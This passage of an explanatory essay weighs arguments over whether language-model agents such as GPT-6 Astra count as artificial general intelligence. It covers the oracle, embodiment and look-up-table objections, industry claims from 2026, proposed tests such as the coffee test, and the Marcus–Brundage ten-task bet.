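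Some of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections depend heavily on the definition of intelligence. Critics say that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. This is true of chess, but the faster learner will probably also learn the next game sooner. Someone who defines intelligence as Chollet does, by how efficiently a system learns new skills, has no reason to accept the reply.

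### An oracle that answers only when asked

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, and therefore that intelligence does not require autonomy.

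Will Conner, one of the readers who objected on Daily Nous, finds this much too hasty. Conner writes that it is plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and that the oracle example gives no reason to reject this idea. Chen and colleagues add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not constitutive of intelligence. Conner points out that a condition can be necessary without being constitutive. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for human thought but is not part of what thinking is.

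The oracle example is still fairly convincing about what the word "intelligent" means. If something could answer hard questions about law, physics and cookery, few people would stop calling it intelligent on learning that it never started a conversation. But the oracle would still have to choose intermediate goals to answer hard questions, as present agents do, so the example shows only that a system can be intelligent without choosing its final goals.

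An oracle would also be bad at jobs that require noticing things nobody has asked about. A night nurse, for example, has to notice that a patient is turning grey. The hospital could ask the oracle every minute whether anything was wrong, much as a harness calls a model on a schedule, but somebody would still have to decide that patients' health was worth asking about.

### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

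In reply to the objection that general intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues say they think people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that motor ability is separable from general intelligence, and that requiring a body reflects a bias towards human beings.

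Daniel Story objects that the bias is in their own definition, which measures a system against what humans can do, including controlling a body. By that definition, the alien might be intelligent without having AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related objection that they slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI.

They could answer Story by saying that moving a body is not a cognitive task. They need an answer like this, because if skilled movement were a large part of the definition, Hawking would have lost his general intelligence when he lost the use of his hands. But physical work also involves thinking. In the butter-delivery test, people did far better than the models of 2025, although neither had to drive the robot's wheels directly. Planning a route and working out what a colleague expects are cognitive tasks by any ordinary standard. Story's objection therefore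 weakens the claim that the models of February 2026 met the definition more than it weakens the claim that intelligence doesn't require a body.

Conner objects that the alien and the brain in a vat are examples of intelligence, but not of general intelligence. Whether this is right depends on what we suppose they can do. An alien that sent only prime numbers would give us little evidence of general intelligence. If it learned English from our broadcasts, explained its planet's history and improved our physics, it would be odd to deny that its intelligence was general.

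A more serious problem is that we can imagine things that could not exist. Even if everyone would call a disembodied alien intelligent, that would not show that intelligence could develop without a body. The brain in a vat has a similar weakness. If the brain came from an adult, it learned what it knows with a body. In the usual philosophical version, a computer also feeds it signals that imitate a world, so it has an environment of a sort.

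Conner notes that Hawking was an embodied human who acted on his own goals with technical help. Doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21, and he had coxed a rowing crew as a student. Like the paralysed person discussed earlier, he therefore provides no evidence about a system that never had a body.

Conner also questions the charge of bias, since people who think intelligence needs a body don't usually mean a human one, and many of them consider octopuses intelligent. In Conner's understanding, they care about whether a system gets feedback from its environment and adapts to it. But that is embeddedness rather than embodiment, and agents that write and test programs get such feedback without a body.

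### A table of every possible answer

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, disputes the second premise. If a table listed every possible typed question, each with a sensible reply that somebody had written in advance, a machine that only looked up replies could handle any task that involves typing. Yet no one would call the machine intelligent, since the only intelligence involved was that of the people who filled in the table.

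No such table could exist, because a keyboard of 50 characters can produce about 9 × 10⁸⁴ strings of 50 characters, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this beside the point, because the example only has to show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. It does show that, and so it refutes any definition of intelligence based purely on the answers a system gives.

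Chen and colleagues need a weaker claim, that good answers are evidence of intelligence. Maudlin agrees that we infer other people's intelligence because it best explains their behaviour, but insists that we also use everything else we know. In a shop, we can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, we know that engineers trained language models on human writing, so human-sounding output is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person.

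The claim that a model only imitates human writing is right about some outputs. For example, a model that writes that it is lonely is imitating the many lonely people whose writing it was trained on. The claim is less persuasive about proofs, because a proof that passes every check is valid even if the model produced it by imitation.

The size of the table also matters again once the argument is about the best explanation. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, so it could store only a tiny fraction of the sums. If it can add any such pair, it must have a method. We also cannot credit whoever wrote the answers in advance, as we can with the table, because nobody had a proof for the Navier–Stokes agents to look up.

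This would not persuade Maudlin, who told another reader that output alone could never be good enough. Maudlin thinks a system must produce its answers in a way that is suitably similar to ours. But we do not know in much detail how we produce our own answers, so it is hard to say how similar the system's way must be. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Comment's reasoning to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But most functionalists also care about how a system's inner states work together, so they can reject the look-up table without ruling out language models.

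### The replies in *Nature*

*Nature* later published replies to the Comment. In one, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. We do not fully understand how the human mind works, but we know that a language model is produced by optimising token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the model does without mentioning intelligence, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

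No machine could meet this standard, because everything a machine does can be explained by its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain works. We also learn less from knowing the training objective than Vannacci suggests. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but that doesn't explain how a mathematician finds a proof. Leon Bergen, the Comment's linguist, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

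In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (also published in a short version in *Nature*), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues weaken the meaning of AGI and mistake benchmark scores for it. In their view, AGI originally required flexible competence in new situations. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this does not mean that they could reason about people.

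Their history is selective. Gubrud already defined AGI by the work it could do, so economic definitions are not a recent corruption. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula scores an agent entirely by the rewards its actions earn and ignores the process inside. We know that the pigeons can't reason about people because they fail at other tasks. Those failures are also behavioural evidence, which suggests using more varied tests rather than giving up on behaviour.

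Better evidence in the reply comes from a comparison of how people and models rate news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Such overconfidence would matter a good deal in a system that had to decide when to ask for help.

Other parts of the reply are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks, and that the models' proofs of open problems mostly recombined known techniques. By November, agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had introduced a completely new construction. The reply is still right that models lack persistent goals and often rely on people to choose and formulate their tasks.

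### "AGI has arrived"

Such claims predate the Comment. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay in Noema by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do almost any calculation, and later computers only did this better. On this view, GPT-4 was already a general intelligence, though not a very good one.

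In September 2026, two of the industry's most powerful people made the claim about GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch on September 3 that he thought the company had reached general intelligence, but left others to decide for themselves. He was less specific about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he thought the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. He also said that whether a system remembers things in its parameters or in written notes is a detail, which is close to Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto's notebook.

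Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for training Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. Kahn reports that Huang had made the same claim about earlier models in March, arguing that an AI could build a billion-dollar company.

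A financial interest does not make a claim false, but the claim cannot be checked without a definition. According to The Next Web, by AGI Brockman meant "systems generally smarter than humans". The definition in OpenAI's charter is stricter, requiring systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's results on the Remote Labor Index fell far short of that, so AGI had not arrived by the charter's definition.

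Astra had nearly mastered ARC Prize's games with one of the two harnesses, but ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI either. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh said that the games measure only a specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Tests that Astra has not taken

When the AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. That test now looks too easy, because if developers do not understand how their models' abilities arise, almost anything a model writes might pass, however dull.

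The evidence on Astra covers reasoning, browsing, computer use, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but several of the older tests take place in the physical world. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine has to solve problems using whatever objects are there. The Robot Student Test requires it to attend university and earn a degree as a human student would, and Wozniak's coffee test requires it to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

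Astra could take these tests only by controlling a robot. It failed most of XDOF's trials with stationary robot arms, and a stranger's kitchen would be much harder, so it would very probably fail the coffee test today.

People once commonly expected an intelligent machine to have physical skills. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease cars and get into fights, as well as read Shakespeare and tell jokes, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most of the field moved to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind computing. If so, many people stopped requiring a body because robots were disappointing, not because someone had shown that a machine can be intelligent without one.

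The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a stronger model than Astra. This is a fair point about Astra but not a strong one against AGI in general, since the stronger model could presumably do most of what Astra can.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Another proposed test comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should expect to gain only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%.

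In shortened form, the tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
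- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check

None of these tasks requires a body. A list Marcus drew up in 2022 included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the bet does not. So even Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models, was willing to bet on a test that a system could pass without a body. The tasks also require little autonomy in the stronger senses, although the prize-worthy ones must be done with little or no human help.

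Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than general intelligence. Some competent professional could do each of seven of the ten tasks, but the other three would be the achievement of a lifetime. Passing requires eight, so a system must do at least one of those three, which nearly everyone reading this would fail to do. Failing would therefore be poor evidence against general intelligence, though passing would be strong evidence for it.

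According to a post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. That seems too strict, since Astra learned nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games and translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. Marcus could reply that the tasks call for "any proof" and commercial video games, while Astra handled one proof and small puzzle games. The Navier–Stokes result would surely count as a prize-worthy discovery if a person had made it, but people guided the agents, so the judges would have to decide how much human help to allow.

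### How the verdict changes

The examples in this dispute fare very differently depending on what one requires of a general intelligence.

| Requirement | Look-up table | Oracle | Hawking in later life | Leading language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers on a wide range of subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working answers out instead of looking them up | No | Depends on how it works | Yes | Yes, for many problems |
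| Choosing its own final goals | No | No | Yes | Only within limits that people set |
| Skilled control of a body | No | No | No | Poor, through robots |

The first requirement alone is too weak, because the look-up table meets it. Adding the second excludes the table but not language models, so anyone who requires only these two should accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion, though not necessarily all their arguments. Skilled movement is a poor requirement because it excludes Hawking. Defenders of embodiment do better to require a living body, as Jaeger does, or a past spent in one, as in the developmental argument.

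Only one of these conditions, that a system choose its own final goals, separates Hawking from the agents. But it also excludes the oracle, however wise its answers, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why a system that could teach every university subject would not be generally intelligent.
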